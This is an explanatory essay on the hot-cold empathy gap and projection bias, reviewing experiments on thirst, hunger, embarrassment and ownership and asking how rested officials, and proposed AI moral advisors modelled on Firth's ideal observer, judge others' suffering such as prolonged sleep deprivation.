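# Hot-cold empathy gaps: how people misjudge others' pain and cravings, and what this means for human and machine moral judges

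## Hot states, cold states and the ideal observer

The hot-cold empathy gap is the error people make when they predict feelings or behaviour in a bodily or emotional state they are not in. People who have just eaten underestimate hunger, for example, and hungry people buy food they will not want the next day. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein set out the theory in *Out of Control* (1996), and psychologists have since looked for the gap in pain, thirst, drug craving, fear and embarrassment. The gap matters because people who are calm, fed and rested make many of the formal decisions about people who are distressed, hungry or tired.

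An official who has slept for eight hours might have to decide whether keeping a detainee awake for 48 hours counts as severe suffering. "Severe" matters legally because it is part of the definition of torture in the UN Convention against Torture. The UN Committee against Torture regards "sleep deprivation for prolonged periods" as torture, as Physicians for Human Rights notes, but there is no agreed legal definition of "prolonged". So the official has to imagine what the second night is like. She draws on her own memories of being tired, which seem fairly mild after a good night's sleep.

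Officials in the George W. Bush administration faced questions of this kind. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crossing the Line*, they played down the distress that stress postures and waterboarding cause, both in court and in the media, and insisted that these techniques were not torture. Loewenstein and two colleagues saw the denials as a perfect demonstration of the empathy gap. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the officials also had legal and political reasons to talk as they did, and a public statement is poor evidence of what someone privately imagines. We need experiments to find out whether a rested person misjudges exhaustion, and we need to define some terms before discussing them.

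### Visceral states

A visceral state is a bodily or emotional condition that pushes a person towards action. Loewenstein, who wrote of "visceral factors", defined them by two features. They feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad), and they change how much a person wants particular things. Pain, for example, feels bad and makes painkillers more attractive. He included hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug cravings, but distinguished them all from tastes. A taste for barbecued chicken is fairly stable, whereas hunger comes and goes within hours and makes a person worse off even if what she eats stays the same.

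A person is in a hot state when she is under the influence of a visceral state such as pain or hunger, and in a cold state when she is free of it. The terms apply to one visceral state at a time. A patient with a broken wrist and a full stomach is hot with respect to pain and cold with respect to hunger, so she may be a poor judge of another person's hunger even though she is suffering herself.

The effect of a hot state also depends on its strength. Someone slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early. At moderate strength, people struggle for self-control, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room. At the highest strength, they hardly make a decision at all. As Loewenstein put it, "No one decides to fall asleep at the wheel, but many people do." As the state grows stronger, attention narrows to the present moment and whatever would relieve the state. It also narrows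 to the self, which is why interrogators have used hunger and lack of sleep to make strong-willed people betray their friends.

Writers disagree about how broad the category of hot states is. In the doctoral thesis *Thinking about Feeling*, Nordgren (2007) knew of only one published study that had found the empathy gap outside bodily drives such as hunger and pain, and that study was about the fear of embarrassment. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) draws on several experiments on embarrassment and on people's reluctance to part with their possessions. However, the evidence on bodily states is more relevant to an official assessing sleeplessness.

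### Sorting the gaps

In a cold-to-hot gap, a person in a cold state underestimates the force of a hot one. In a hot-to-cold gap, a person in a hot state overestimates how much her current concerns matter to someone in a cold state, or will matter to her later. People can make either error about others or about their own past or future selves. The examples below adapt cases from Loewenstein and Nordgren.

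| State of the judge | Whose state, and when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Her own, in the future | A smoker with no craving at the moment insists that she can quit whenever she likes |
| Cold | Her own, in the past | A runner blames herself for slowing down in the last mile, having forgotten how exhausted she was |
| Cold | Someone else's | A man with a sound back hears about a friend's back trouble, and it has little reality for him |
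| Hot | Her own, in the future | A hungry shopper fills the trolley with food she will not want after dinner |
| Hot | Someone else's | A parent who is hot from carrying a baby assumes that the baby is hot too |

Real cases rarely fit the table's categories so neatly. Nordgren's example of a cold-to-hot gap is the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who was addicted to opium. When sober, Coleridge hired porters to keep him out of the opium dens by force, and when the craving rose he hired a second set of porters to scare off the first. The example fits only partly, because the sober Coleridge plainly foresaw the craving but not how resourceful it would make him.

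Researchers have demonstrated hot-to-cold gaps less often than cold-to-hot ones. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that this reflects researchers' interests more than how common each gap is, because cold-to-hot errors bear directly on addiction, sexual risk and other behaviour that people want to change.

### What Loewenstein proposed in 1996

Loewenstein set out to explain why people act against their own interest. Addicts relapse and dieters binge, often knowing at the time that they will regret it, and decision theory had no good account of this. He argued that a visceral state has a disproportionate influence on behaviour while it is present, crowding out nearly every other goal. He also argued that people give the same state too little weight, or none, when it lies in the future or the past, or when someone else is experiencing it.

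He broke this down into seven statements, which he called propositions to mark them as tentative, and gave most of them a mathematical form. The total value of a plan is

U = Σₜ u(xₜ, aₜ, t)

where xₜ lists what the person consumes at time t and aₜ lists the strength of each visceral state at that time. Standard decision theory leaves out the a terms. With them in place one can write down what it means to underestimate a future state. Let v(x, a, 0) be the value a person actually places on consuming x, at the moment of consuming it, when the relevant state has strength a. Let v̂ be the value she predicted beforehand. Take a stronger state a* and a weaker one a. The proposition is that

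if v̂(x*, a*, 0) = v̂(x, a, 0), then v(x*, a*, 0) > v(x, a, 0).

Suppose a smoker expects that one cigarette under a strong craving will be worth as much to him as three under a mild one. When the strong craving arrives, that one cigarette is worth more to him than three would be under a mild craving. According to the proposition about memory, people also underestimate the effect of a strong state when they look back. If two experiences mattered equally at the time, the one that happened under the stronger state later seems to have mattered less.

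Loewenstein also distinguished giving a future state little weight from failing to predict what it will make one do. The two can have opposite effects. Someone who cares little about tomorrow morning's misery will readily put her alarm clock out of reach, but she may see no need to if she doesn't foresee that she would otherwise switch it off and go back to sleep.

The last of the seven propositions extends the scheme to other people, on the view that I relate to them roughly as I relate to my own later self. When I decide on someone's behalf, I will tend to ignore his visceral states and underestimate what they make him do, and afterwards his conduct will look as baffling as my own past lapses. Van Boven and colleagues' dual judgment model covers how a judge gets from her own imagined reaction to someone else's. Loewenstein cited the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who wrote that a person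 outside the sufferer's body can grasp at best "a shadowy fraction" of how bad the pain is. Scarry thought this was unique to pain and blamed the poverty of language. Loewenstein disagreed on both counts, since he found much the same gap for fear and hunger, and between a person and her own past pain, which she doesn't have to put into words for anyone.

He had little evidence for this last step. He cited a friend's story of passengers fighting over oxygen masks on a diving aircraft, the novelist William Styron's memoir of depression, and the finding that people underestimate how many others would obey orders to give electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The Milgram finding concerns social pressure, which is at most distantly related to thirst. One of his cases points the other way. Edward Gibson, a vaudeville performer who felt no pain, let an audience member push 50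 or 60 pins into him up to their heads, and the spectators, by one historian's account, "instinctively supplied the pain he did not feel". People who are comfortable can evidently overestimate suffering too, at least when they can see its apparent cause. In 1996 the claim about other people was still mostly an untested argument by analogy.

### Remembering that it hurt

Loewenstein uses memory to explain why people who have been exhausted or in pain have trouble judging it later. People can call up a face or a tune at will, and picturing a scene engages many of the brain systems used in seeing, but pain seems to be different. The psychologist Stephen Morley distinguished three meanings of "remembering a pain": feeling it again; recalling what it was like and how strong it was, without feeling it; and recalling only the circumstances. When Morley asked people about a painful event in their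 past, 59% could recall at least some aspect of the sensation, 41% reported no recall of it, and nobody reported feeling the pain again. One participant remembered the pain getting worse and worse but could not remember "what the pain felt like at all".

So a person may remember that something hurt without being able to feel the pain again. Loewenstein allowed for exceptions. Some amputees report pains in the missing limb that resemble an earlier injury, and events that are easy to picture, such as a visit to the dentist, can bring back dread even if they do not bring back the pain.

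People should find it hardest to recall the force of discomforts they can't picture, and his examples of these are close to the official's case. An interviewer of hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror told him about people who had betrayed friends or family after their captors forced them to stand for hours or kept them from sleeping. Years later, the memory may have haunted them all the more because they could no longer understand why they had given in to such seemingly "mild" methods. A study of 220 American airmen captured in the Korean War made a similar point about guilt after interrogation. If people who went through such treatment can't later understand why they gave in, an official who has only missed a few nights' sleep is unlikely to understand it either.

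This argument is incomplete, though, because someone who cannot feel a pain again can still judge it correctly. A woman may remember labour as the worst pain of her life and rank it accurately against a broken arm, yet feel no pain as she says so. In about half of the studies on memory of childbirth pain, women recalled the pain accurately or even exaggerated it slightly. In the other half, they remembered less pain than they had reported at the time. The memory findings make a cold-to-hot gap plausible but do not establish it.

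### What a judge can get wrong

The official can misjudge how intense the fortieth hour awake feels to the person living through it. She can misjudge how strongly that feeling drives behaviour, and so whether he will sign a false confession to be allowed to lie down. She can also misjudge how much his suffering should count morally against the information the interrogators hope to get, or against a legal threshold.

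People can make one of these errors without the other. Loewenstein observed that someone can know they will be cold next week without appreciating what the cold will do to their resolve. Nordgren draws a related distinction between predicting how an event will make us feel and predicting how a feeling will make us act. People tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings, which psychologists call the impact bias. Students in one study expected living in California rather than the Midwest to make a large difference to happiness, but students in the two places were equally happy. In the empathy gap, people underestimate how strongly a feeling will affect what they do, so it would be false to say in general that people "underestimate feelings".

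Judging how much a pain matters morally is different from estimating its intensity or predicting what the sufferer will do. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Nordgren and Loewenstein later ran experiments on interrogation with Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell, in which participants judged both how much pain a tactic produces and whether it should count as torture. Two people can agree about the pain but disagree about whether the tactic is torture. A psychologist can check an estimate of intensity against the sufferer's own report, and a prediction of behaviour against what the sufferer does, but no such measurement settles how much the pain ought to count.

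Empathic accuracy is how closely a judgment matches the other person's report or behaviour, so it can be checked. Empathic concern is caring about another's suffering, whether or not one estimates it correctly. People call both "empathy" in everyday speech, and the two are easy to confuse because they feel alike. Loewenstein had been sympathetic about his friend's bad back, but he felt deeply for the man only when something gave in his own back while he was gardening. His concern rose, but nobody checked whether he now had a better idea of the friend's pain or had simply supplied his own. A study by Hodges and colleagues, which Van Boven and colleagues describe, did check accuracy. New mothers reported more concern for other new mothers, and a better understanding of them, than pregnant women who had never given birth did, but they were no better at working out what was going on in those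 mothers' minds.

### The ideal observer

For moral weight, philosophers have proposed using the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined judge whose approval or disapproval is said to fix or reveal what is right. The best-known version is Roderick Firth's (1952). Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists six conditions for Firth's observer. The observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning it can visualise, imagine and use all of that information at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and in every other respect normal. Firth meant "dispassionate" strongly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes him as requiring a judge "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all". He conceded that any plausible description of such a being would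 be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* uses this remark to argue against him, on the ground that a judge so far removed from human sensibilities has no clear claim to bind or motivate us.

No human being meets these conditions, but that alone does not refute the theory. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, points out that the theory offers an account of what makes acts right and does not tell anyone to deliberate by pretending to be omniscient. People need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, much as a zoologist can predict a bat's behaviour without having echolocation. The empathy gap is a problem for this reply because it would make those predictions systematically wrong. A judge who errs at random about suffering may be right on average, but one who is always rested when she rules on sleeplessness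 will err in the same direction each time. Firth's conditions are also odd because his observer is permanently in a cold state yet imagines every hot state perfectly. If Loewenstein is right, being in a cold state is what keeps human beings from imagining hot states well. Philosophers disagree over whether imagining suffering well enough to judge it requires feeling something of it or only representing it accurately.

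A machine might come closer than a person to being the dispassionate judge Firth described. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software that would advise people on moral choices, modelled on Firth's observer but working from each user's own values. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent by design. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) takes their proposal as the foundational model for such systems. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes the hope for "emotionally detached evaluations", and reports the objection that moral values depend too much on context and personal experience for a machine to embody them in stable form. Even if a machine is dispassionate, it may not meet Firth's further requirement that the judge be omnipercipient, which the official who had slept eight hours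 struggled to meet. Can human beings, in whatever state they happen to be, imagine what others suffer well enough to judge it? And is an AI that cannot feel pain any worse placed to do so?

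## The view that calm people project their own state onto others

George Loewenstein and three psychologists who have worked with him, Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and Loran Nordgren, think people often misjudge what others go through because they start from themselves. Someone who wants to know how a stranger feels imagines how she would feel in his place. Her current state leads her to the wrong answer, which she then applies to him. If this is right, good intentions won't stop an official who has to rule on sleep deprivation from misjudging it, because she imagines the detainee's position as her rested self would experience it. A lifetime of getting tired and recovering may not help her either. In an interview for Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein said of such changes in state that "it just seems we don't learn about this".

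### How a hot state changes a person

People might misjudge hot states because they remember pain poorly. Van Boven and colleagues give another reason in their 2013 chapter: a strong emotion changes how a person thinks in at least four ways, and she can observe little of this in herself, even while it is happening.

It narrows her attention, as Loewenstein described in 1996. Frightening things, for instance, catch and hold attention. To predict this from a cold state, she would have to imagine not noticing things she notices now. Emotion also shrinks psychological distance, which is how far away an event or object seems. Events that people feel strongly about seem closer, and threatening objects look physically nearer than harmless ones.

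Emotion also affects construal, meaning how people interpret what is in front of them. People who have been listening to depressing music see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces, and smiles look less genuine to people in a sad mood. Finally, emotion changes what people are inclined to do. Anger makes them surer of their conclusions and readier to act on them, while sadness makes them passive. Disgust lowers the value they put on objects unrelated to what disgusted them.

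Van Boven and colleagues conclude that a person feeling a strong emotion is almost a different person from her calm self. Predicting what I would do if terrified is then about as hard as predicting what a stranger would do. The official may accurately picture the cell, the lamp and the clock, but she is less likely to picture how little next month's trial matters to someone who could lie down now by signing a piece of paper.

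The experiments behind this list mostly concern what emotions do to people. The further claim that people fail to foresee these changes needs support from experiments in which people make predictions.

### The projection formula

In 1996 Loewenstein had proposed that people underestimate hot states, without specifying by how much. In 2003 he and two other economists offered a simple rule. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argued that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. A diner knows that she will be less hungry by the end of the meal, but she still orders too much. Projection bias is this tendency to predict tastes or feelings in another state as if they lay closer to those of one's present state than they do. In its simplest form,

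ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person consumes or undergoes, s is the state she will be in, and s′ is the state she is in now. The true utility of c to her in state s is u(c, s), and ũ is the utility she predicts. Predicted utility is (1 − α) times the utility of c in s plus α times its utility in s′, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

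Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.4 and that an hour's sleep is worth 100 units to a woman who has been awake for 40 hours and 10 units to her when she is well rested. While rested, she predicts that the hour would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 units after 40 hours awake, which is 36 too few. This is a cold-to-hot gap. After 40 hours awake, she predicts that an hour's sleep will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 units once she has recovered, which is 36 too many. The same bias produces this hot-to-cold gap.

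The size of the error is α times the difference between the two states. So with the same α, a judge who is somewhat short of sleep should make a smaller mistake about extreme exhaustion than one who is fully rested. Mistakes should be largest for the most extreme suffering, because it is furthest from the judge's own state.

Loewenstein and his co-authors thought this version was too restrictive to be a general definition. It requires the same α for every kind of state, so someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would be equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. It also rules out a person who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. They also knew of one possible exception to the claim that people correctly predict the direction of change, since people seem to expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it.

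### Starting from oneself

The formula concerns a person's own future, so to extend it to other people, the theory needs an account of how we judge them. Adam Smith gave one in 1759, when he wrote that a man at his ease can form an idea of what his brother suffers on the rack only by imagining what he himself would feel there. Van Boven and Loewenstein developed this idea into the dual judgment model, in which people first predict how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for the ways they think that person differs from them. For example, a woman wondering whether a colleague would enjoy karaoke first asks whether she would enjoy it, then adjusts her answer because she thinks he is more outgoing.

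Either judgment can be wrong. She may know exactly how outgoing he is and still get the answer wrong because she misjudged her own nerves. In the invented example above, a rested official who estimates 64 units for herself may also think the detainee is hardier than she is, and lower her estimate even further below 100.

There is some direct evidence that people judge others' feelings by first imagining themselves in the same situation. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked students to imagine the feelings of three hikers in Alaska who had to go without food for several days after an incident with a bear. When the students described how they did this, 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. The students attended a university known for outdoor sports, which may have made this easier.

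In a later study, Van Boven and colleagues used ordeals much further from the participants' own experience. They asked 139 students to think about either Tom, an executive who had had testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son had nearly died during a difficult birth. The students then rated how far they had mentally changed places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (the main strategy). Women averaged 2.17 for Sheila and 1.27 for Tom, while men averaged 1.73 for Tom and 0.98 for Sheila. Students changed places less with someone whose ordeal they could never have, but they still did so a good deal. About half said they had been through something similar, giving examples such as "Serious flu", a cheating boyfriend and an unfair grade from a professor.

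These are people's own reports of how they reasoned, and the second study used a leading question. It is also a little awkward to use such reports to support a theory that people have poor insight into their own minds. Still, it is easy to see how a student could go wrong if she uses her memory of flu to imagine cancer.

### Hikers, dancers and coffee mugs

Van Boven and Loewenstein tested whether people's present state affects their judgment of others by surveying people at a campus gym. They offered people a bottle of water for filling in a short survey, and randomly assigned them to do so either just before or just after at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. Of those surveyed before exercise, 57% thought thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers than hunger, compared with 88% of those surveyed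 after. The share who thought the hikers would regret not bringing water more than not bringing food was 52% before exercise and 82% after. The results were similar when people imagined themselves lost in the woods, with 61% before exercise and 92% after saying thirst would be more unpleasant.

This is good evidence that thirst changes how people imagine other people's thirst, but it doesn't show who was right, because nobody asked actual lost hikers. The people who had not yet exercised may have underestimated thirst, or those who had just exercised may have overestimated it. Researchers have read such results both ways. Van Boven and colleagues treat the gym study as an example of cold people underestimating thirst. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth, who ran similar experiments in 2012, wrote in their abstract that thirsty people thought others were "overly bothered by thirst" (quoted in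 Bownds, 2012, *We don't project our visceral states*).

The experiments on embarrassment avoid this problem because the researchers could observe what people actually did. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) gave questionnaires to 270 students in a lecture hall while Rick James's song "Super Freak" played. Half had a real offer of $5 to dance alone to the song for one minute in front of the class, and the other half imagined having that offer. Everyone also guessed whether another randomly chosen student with the real offer would accept it. Of the students imagining the offer, 31% said they would dance, compared with 8% of those with the real offer who agreed to.

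An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar design, with 174 students who considered miming things such as a blender, a porcupine or a roll of scotch tape. The table gives the results of both experiments. The dollar figures are the lowest payments for which people would perform, or thought that others would.

| | Dancing | Miming |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to perform for $5, real offer | 8% | 15% |
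| Said they would, imagined offer | 31% | 31% |
| Guess about others, by people imagining the offer | 36% | 43% |
| Guess about others, by people with a real offer | 16% (printed as 31%) | 39% |
| Own lowest price, real offer | $52.88 | $19.61 |
| Own lowest price, imagined offer | $21.07 | $11.24 |
| Guess about others' price, by people imagining the offer | $12.71 | $8.57 |
| Guess about others' price, by people with a real offer | $19.22 | $11.32 |

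One published figure for dancing is almost certainly a mistake. The 2005 paper and the 2013 chapter both say that 31% of students with a real offer thought the other student would dance. The paper's exact figure is 31.01%, which no whole number of the 132 students in that group would produce. The test statistics printed beside it fit 21 students, or 16%. The correction helps the theory, because it means that facing a real dance brought people's guesses about others much closer to the truth.

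The other rows give the projection view less support. Students who might really have to mime guessed that 39% of their classmates would agree to do it, but only 15% did. Students who only imagined the offer guessed slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Both groups' guesses about price were also far too low. Most of the error about miming therefore can't have come from being in a cold state. Van Boven and colleagues attribute it to the second judgment, because people tend to believe that others are less easily embarrassed than they are. Someone in the same hot state as the person they are judging can still badly underestimate its effect on that person.

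Many people may also say that they would dance simply because agreeing to an imaginary offer has no consequences. In two later experiments, according to Medical Xpress' *The illusion of courage* (2012), students who had watched film clips that made them frightened or angry were much more accurate in predicting that they would not want to perform. The clips changed their emotions without making the performance any more real, so emotion itself seems to affect these predictions. But a bad mood may simply put people off dancing.

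Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, asked 27 people how much they would pay to avoid eating foods such as pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi. People usually name higher prices when no real money is at stake. These participants offered more when the choice was real, which makes sense if they underestimated their disgust more than the pain of paying when the choice was imaginary. But everyone made the imaginary choices first, so seeing the same foods a second time could have affected their bids. The experiment also tested people's predictions about themselves, not about others.

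The mug experiments studied a milder hot state. People usually demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave Cornell University travel mugs to about half of the students in several classes. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept, and the others stated the highest price they would pay. Each group then guessed the other's price. Across the first two studies, with 104 students, owners wanted $5.78 on average, but buyers guessed $4.18. Buyers would pay $1.69 on average, but owners guessed $3.30.

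The errors persisted when the researchers offered $2 for an accurate guess, and when students guessed the other side's price before stating their own. They were no smaller among students whose course had illustrated the endowment effect with a very similar mug experiment.

In a further study, the mistake cost people money. The researchers gave "buyer's agents" $10 to make a single offer for an owner's mug, and let them keep the change if the owner accepted. On average, the agents thought owners would want $5.45, but owners wanted $7.38. The agents offered $6.19 on average, and only a quarter of the offers succeeded. They made an average of 93 cents, but would have made $1.50 by offering $8.

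The mug prices also give a rough estimate of α. Each group's guess lay 39% of the way from the other group's true price to its own, so an α of about 0.4 fits both groups, as the simple formula requires. But prices aren't utilities, and the formula was meant for predictions about one's own future. The agreement also disappears in a later experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, in which 76 students owned or considered buying a chocolate bar or a highlighter pen. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for owners of either object, 0.8 for buyers of highlighters and nearly 1 for buyers of chocolate, who hardly adjusted at all.

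Van Boven and colleagues found larger errors in dollars for chocolate than for highlighters, and took this as a sign that empathy gaps grow with emotion. But owners and buyers also differed more in how they valued chocolate, and the owners' error was about the same share of that difference for both objects.

It is unclear how much the mug studies have to do with suffering. Van Boven and colleagues argue that owners are in a hot state because they feel the prospect of losing the mug. But owners' prices were close to the campus shop's price of $5.95, so some students may just have been thinking about what a mug costs. Traub (2016) returned to the question with 40 students in an undergraduate thesis, *The Endowment Effect*. Buyers again tended to guess too low, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). With so few participants, the study does little to confirm or undermine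 the original finding.

### Does the error travel through the self?

The experiments described so far show that people make similar errors about themselves and about others. The dual judgment model also requires that the first error cause the second. To support this claim, Van Boven and colleagues used path models, which are sets of regressions drawn as arrows. The number on each arrow indicates how closely two measurements are related when the others are held constant.

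In the miming experiment, students with a real offer predicted that others would ask for more money than students with an imaginary offer did (a standardised weight of 0.15). When the researchers added each student's own price to the regression, that weight fell to 0.01, and the student's own price had a weight of 0.64. Among students who named the same price, then, those with real and imaginary offers made almost the same predictions about others. The hikers data had the same pattern. Exercise was associated with thirst, thirst was associated with what people predicted for themselves, and only those self-predictions were associated with what they predicted for the hikers.

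In the dancing experiment, students also estimated how much the other student had thought about being judged by the audience and about the $5. If people predicted others' behaviour by picturing their thoughts, these estimates should have correlated with their guesses about the other student's price. They did not, although students' own thoughts about being judged correlated closely with the prices they set themselves. People seem to have started from what they would charge and adjusted from there, without thinking much about what was on the other student's mind.

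This fits the dual judgment model well, but it can't prove that self-predictions cause predictions about others, because the researchers measured self-predictions without manipulating them. Students answered both questions on the same form within minutes. Some may have thought of dancing as more humiliating than others did, which would have raised both answers without either one causing the other. Causation could also run the other way, if students first considered what people in general would charge and then placed themselves in relation to that. The main model for the dancing study was "saturated", meaning it had an arrow for every possible connection. Such a model reproduces the correlations exactly whichever way the arrows point, so its fit is no evidence about direction. Van Boven and colleagues also tried a simpler model with only the arrows their theory required. It fitted well too,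 but that doesn't rule out a shared cause.

A better test would change people's predictions about themselves and then see whether their predictions about others changed too. The researchers came closest to this in an experiment where they gave some of the buyer's agents a mug of their own.

### Political opponents and quenched thirst

If people adjust for differences between themselves and others, they should project less onto someone who seems unlike them. O'Brien and Ellsworth tested this by giving people salty snacks, either with or without water. Everyone then read about a politically active student who got lost while hiking in winter with no food, water or spare clothes. He was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a right-wing Republican who opposed them. When the hiker shared the reader's politics, 71% of the thirsty readers thought thirst would bother him most, compared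 with 20% of those given water, a gap of 51 percentage points. When he held opposing politics, the figures were 37% and 25%, a gap of 12 points.

The researchers found the same with cold. When the hiker shared their politics, people who answered outdoors during a Michigan winter were more likely than people indoors to think he would suffer from the cold. O'Brien and Ellsworth wrote that the effect "evaporated" when he was a political opponent. The 12-point difference that remained for thirst could be due to chance.

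Van Boven and colleagues regard this as support for their model, because people may give their own predicted reaction little weight when the other person is very different. That is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute. If readers had projected onto opponents as much as onto allies, a defender of the model could have said that they correctly saw politics as irrelevant to thirst.

The result also complicates the official's case, because captors often regard detainees as enemies. If she sees her detainee that way, she may project little of her own state onto him, whether she is rested or exhausted. She wouldn't necessarily judge him accurately as a result. Water matters as much to a lost Republican as to a lost Democrat, and people who stop consulting their own thirst have to rely on something else, perhaps a stereotype. The result also suggests that an official who was short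 of sleep might understand a tired colleague better without understanding the detainee any better.

Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found a second limit on projection, which did not linger after people drank. In two studies, people projected thirst onto others more when they were thirsty and had not been able to drink. They projected more onto people who seemed similar to them, but again only while they were still thirsty. This counts against one alternative explanation of the gym study, that exercise merely reminds people that thirst exists, because people who have just quenched their thirst have had the same reminder. If the finding holds for sleep, an official who once stayed up for two nights and then caught up on sleep would have lost whatever insight those nights gave her.

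### Choices for tomorrow and next week

One of the larger experiments on thirst found that making people thirsty had no effect on what they said they would want the next day. In *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned students to eat pretzels for five minutes or sit quietly, then asked whether they would like pretzels or water if they came back the next day. Of the 198 students in the analysis, 20% of those who had eaten pretzels chose pretzels, as did 21% of those who had not.

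The experiment repeated part of a study by Kramer and others (2016), in which 21% of the 33 adults who had eaten pretzels chose pretzels, compared with 66% of the 32 who had not. But Kramer and colleagues had tested the first group in a laboratory and the second after a lecture, so the setting might have caused the difference. Mazachowsky and colleagues also ran the test in a lecture hall, where only 32% of 63 students who had eaten no pretzels chose them for the next day.

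These results are a reason to doubt Kramer's study and to be cautious about small studies of thirst in general. They bear less directly on the lost hikers, because the students were predicting their own wishes rather than another person's feelings. The test was also fairly weak. Students who had eaten pretzels drank more water afterwards (3.6 ounces against 2.5) but rated themselves only slightly thirstier (1.93 against 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 3). About four in five students wanted water anyway, so extra thirst could not have raised that share by much.

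In both groups, thirstier students were more likely to choose water for tomorrow. Projection bias would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in habits. Someone who drinks a lot of water every day may well be thirsty now and sensibly expect to want water tomorrow.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had found clearer evidence for hunger in 1998, among office workers at their workplaces. They asked the workers to choose a snack for the following week, to arrive either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. Some made the choice while hungry and others just after lunch. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin give the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a Mars bar, over an apple or a banana:

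| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Both rows fall from left to right, so people took their future hunger into account. But their present hunger also affected their choices, and it shouldn't have. If we take the hungry–hungry and full–full cells as people's true preferences, people who were full but expected to be hungry moved only 58% of the way towards what hungry people choose, which makes α about 0.4. For people who were hungry but expected to be full, α is about 0.3. Both figures are again rough, because the formula applies to utilities and not to percentages of people.

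Shopping is a natural place to look for the same bias outside experiments. Loewenstein and his co-authors worked out what it would do to someone buying a durable good such as a tent. Suppose the tent will last D days, its value to her averages m̄ per day, today she values a day's use at m₁, and the price is P. Her true expected gain is Dm̄ − P. With projection bias, she sees it as

Dm̄ + αD(m₁ − m̄) − P

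Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tent lasts 50 days, is worth $2 a day on average and costs $120. She should not buy it, because it is worth only $100 to her. But on a sunny day, when camping feels worth $4 a day and α is 0.4, the tent seems to be worth $140 and she buys it. On a grey day she undervalues it. These errors don't cancel out, because she can come back to the shop on the next sunny day but may find it hard to return the tent, so people buy too much.

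An older supermarket study by Richard Nisbett and David Kanouse found that hungry shoppers were more likely than full ones to overestimate how much food they would need, and that they bought more. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because shoppers who arrive hungry may also have less food at home. Together with the office snack study, it is reasonable evidence that hunger biases people's plans for themselves, but neither study tested how people judge another person's hunger.

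### When projection makes suffering look worse

When a condition is lasting, projection bias can make people in a cold state overestimate suffering, rather than underestimate it as the discussion so far would suggest. Loewenstein and his co-authors cite a study in which non-patients rated life on chronic kidney dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted how good their lives would be a year later. Those who received one overestimated how good their lives would be, and those who did not underestimated it.

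The formula can account for this if the "state" is how accustomed someone is to being ill. A healthy person isn't accustomed to dialysis, and she projects that onto a patient who has had years to get used to it. So the same bias makes her underestimate a sudden craving and overestimate the misery of a long illness. This is a strength of the theory, but it means that to predict which way a comfortable judge will err, one also has to know what the sufferer has become used to.

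The overestimates also look like the impact bias. Van Boven and colleagues think the impact bias is compatible with the empathy gap, because both arise when people fail to foresee how they will react to their own emotions. After a setback, people rationalize what happened faster than they expected to, so they feel less bad than they predicted. When they have a craving or face an audience, they do more to stop the feeling than they expected to.

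Van Boven and colleagues also suggest that the direction of the error depends on whether something distracts people from the feeling. Everyday life distracts most people from a disappointment, and they overestimate how bad they will feel because they forget to allow for that. But people who had recently been through a break-up underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day, when reminders are hard to avoid. If that explanation is right, the official is more likely to underestimate how bad the fortieth hour awake feels than to exaggerate it, because an interrogation room has very little to distract a person from wanting to sleep.

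## The view that a judge must feel with others, and the view that accuracy is enough

Suppose the official could look up exactly how bad the fortieth hour awake is, on a scale that also covered toothache and childbirth. Some philosophers think she would then know enough about the detainee's suffering to judge it. Others think she would still be missing something, because she would not have imagined his situation vividly or felt anything of what he feels. The empathy gap is a problem on either view. If accuracy is enough, the gap is a measurement error, and she may correct it by any means that works. But if a judge has to feel with others, the gap weakens the ability she uses to judge.

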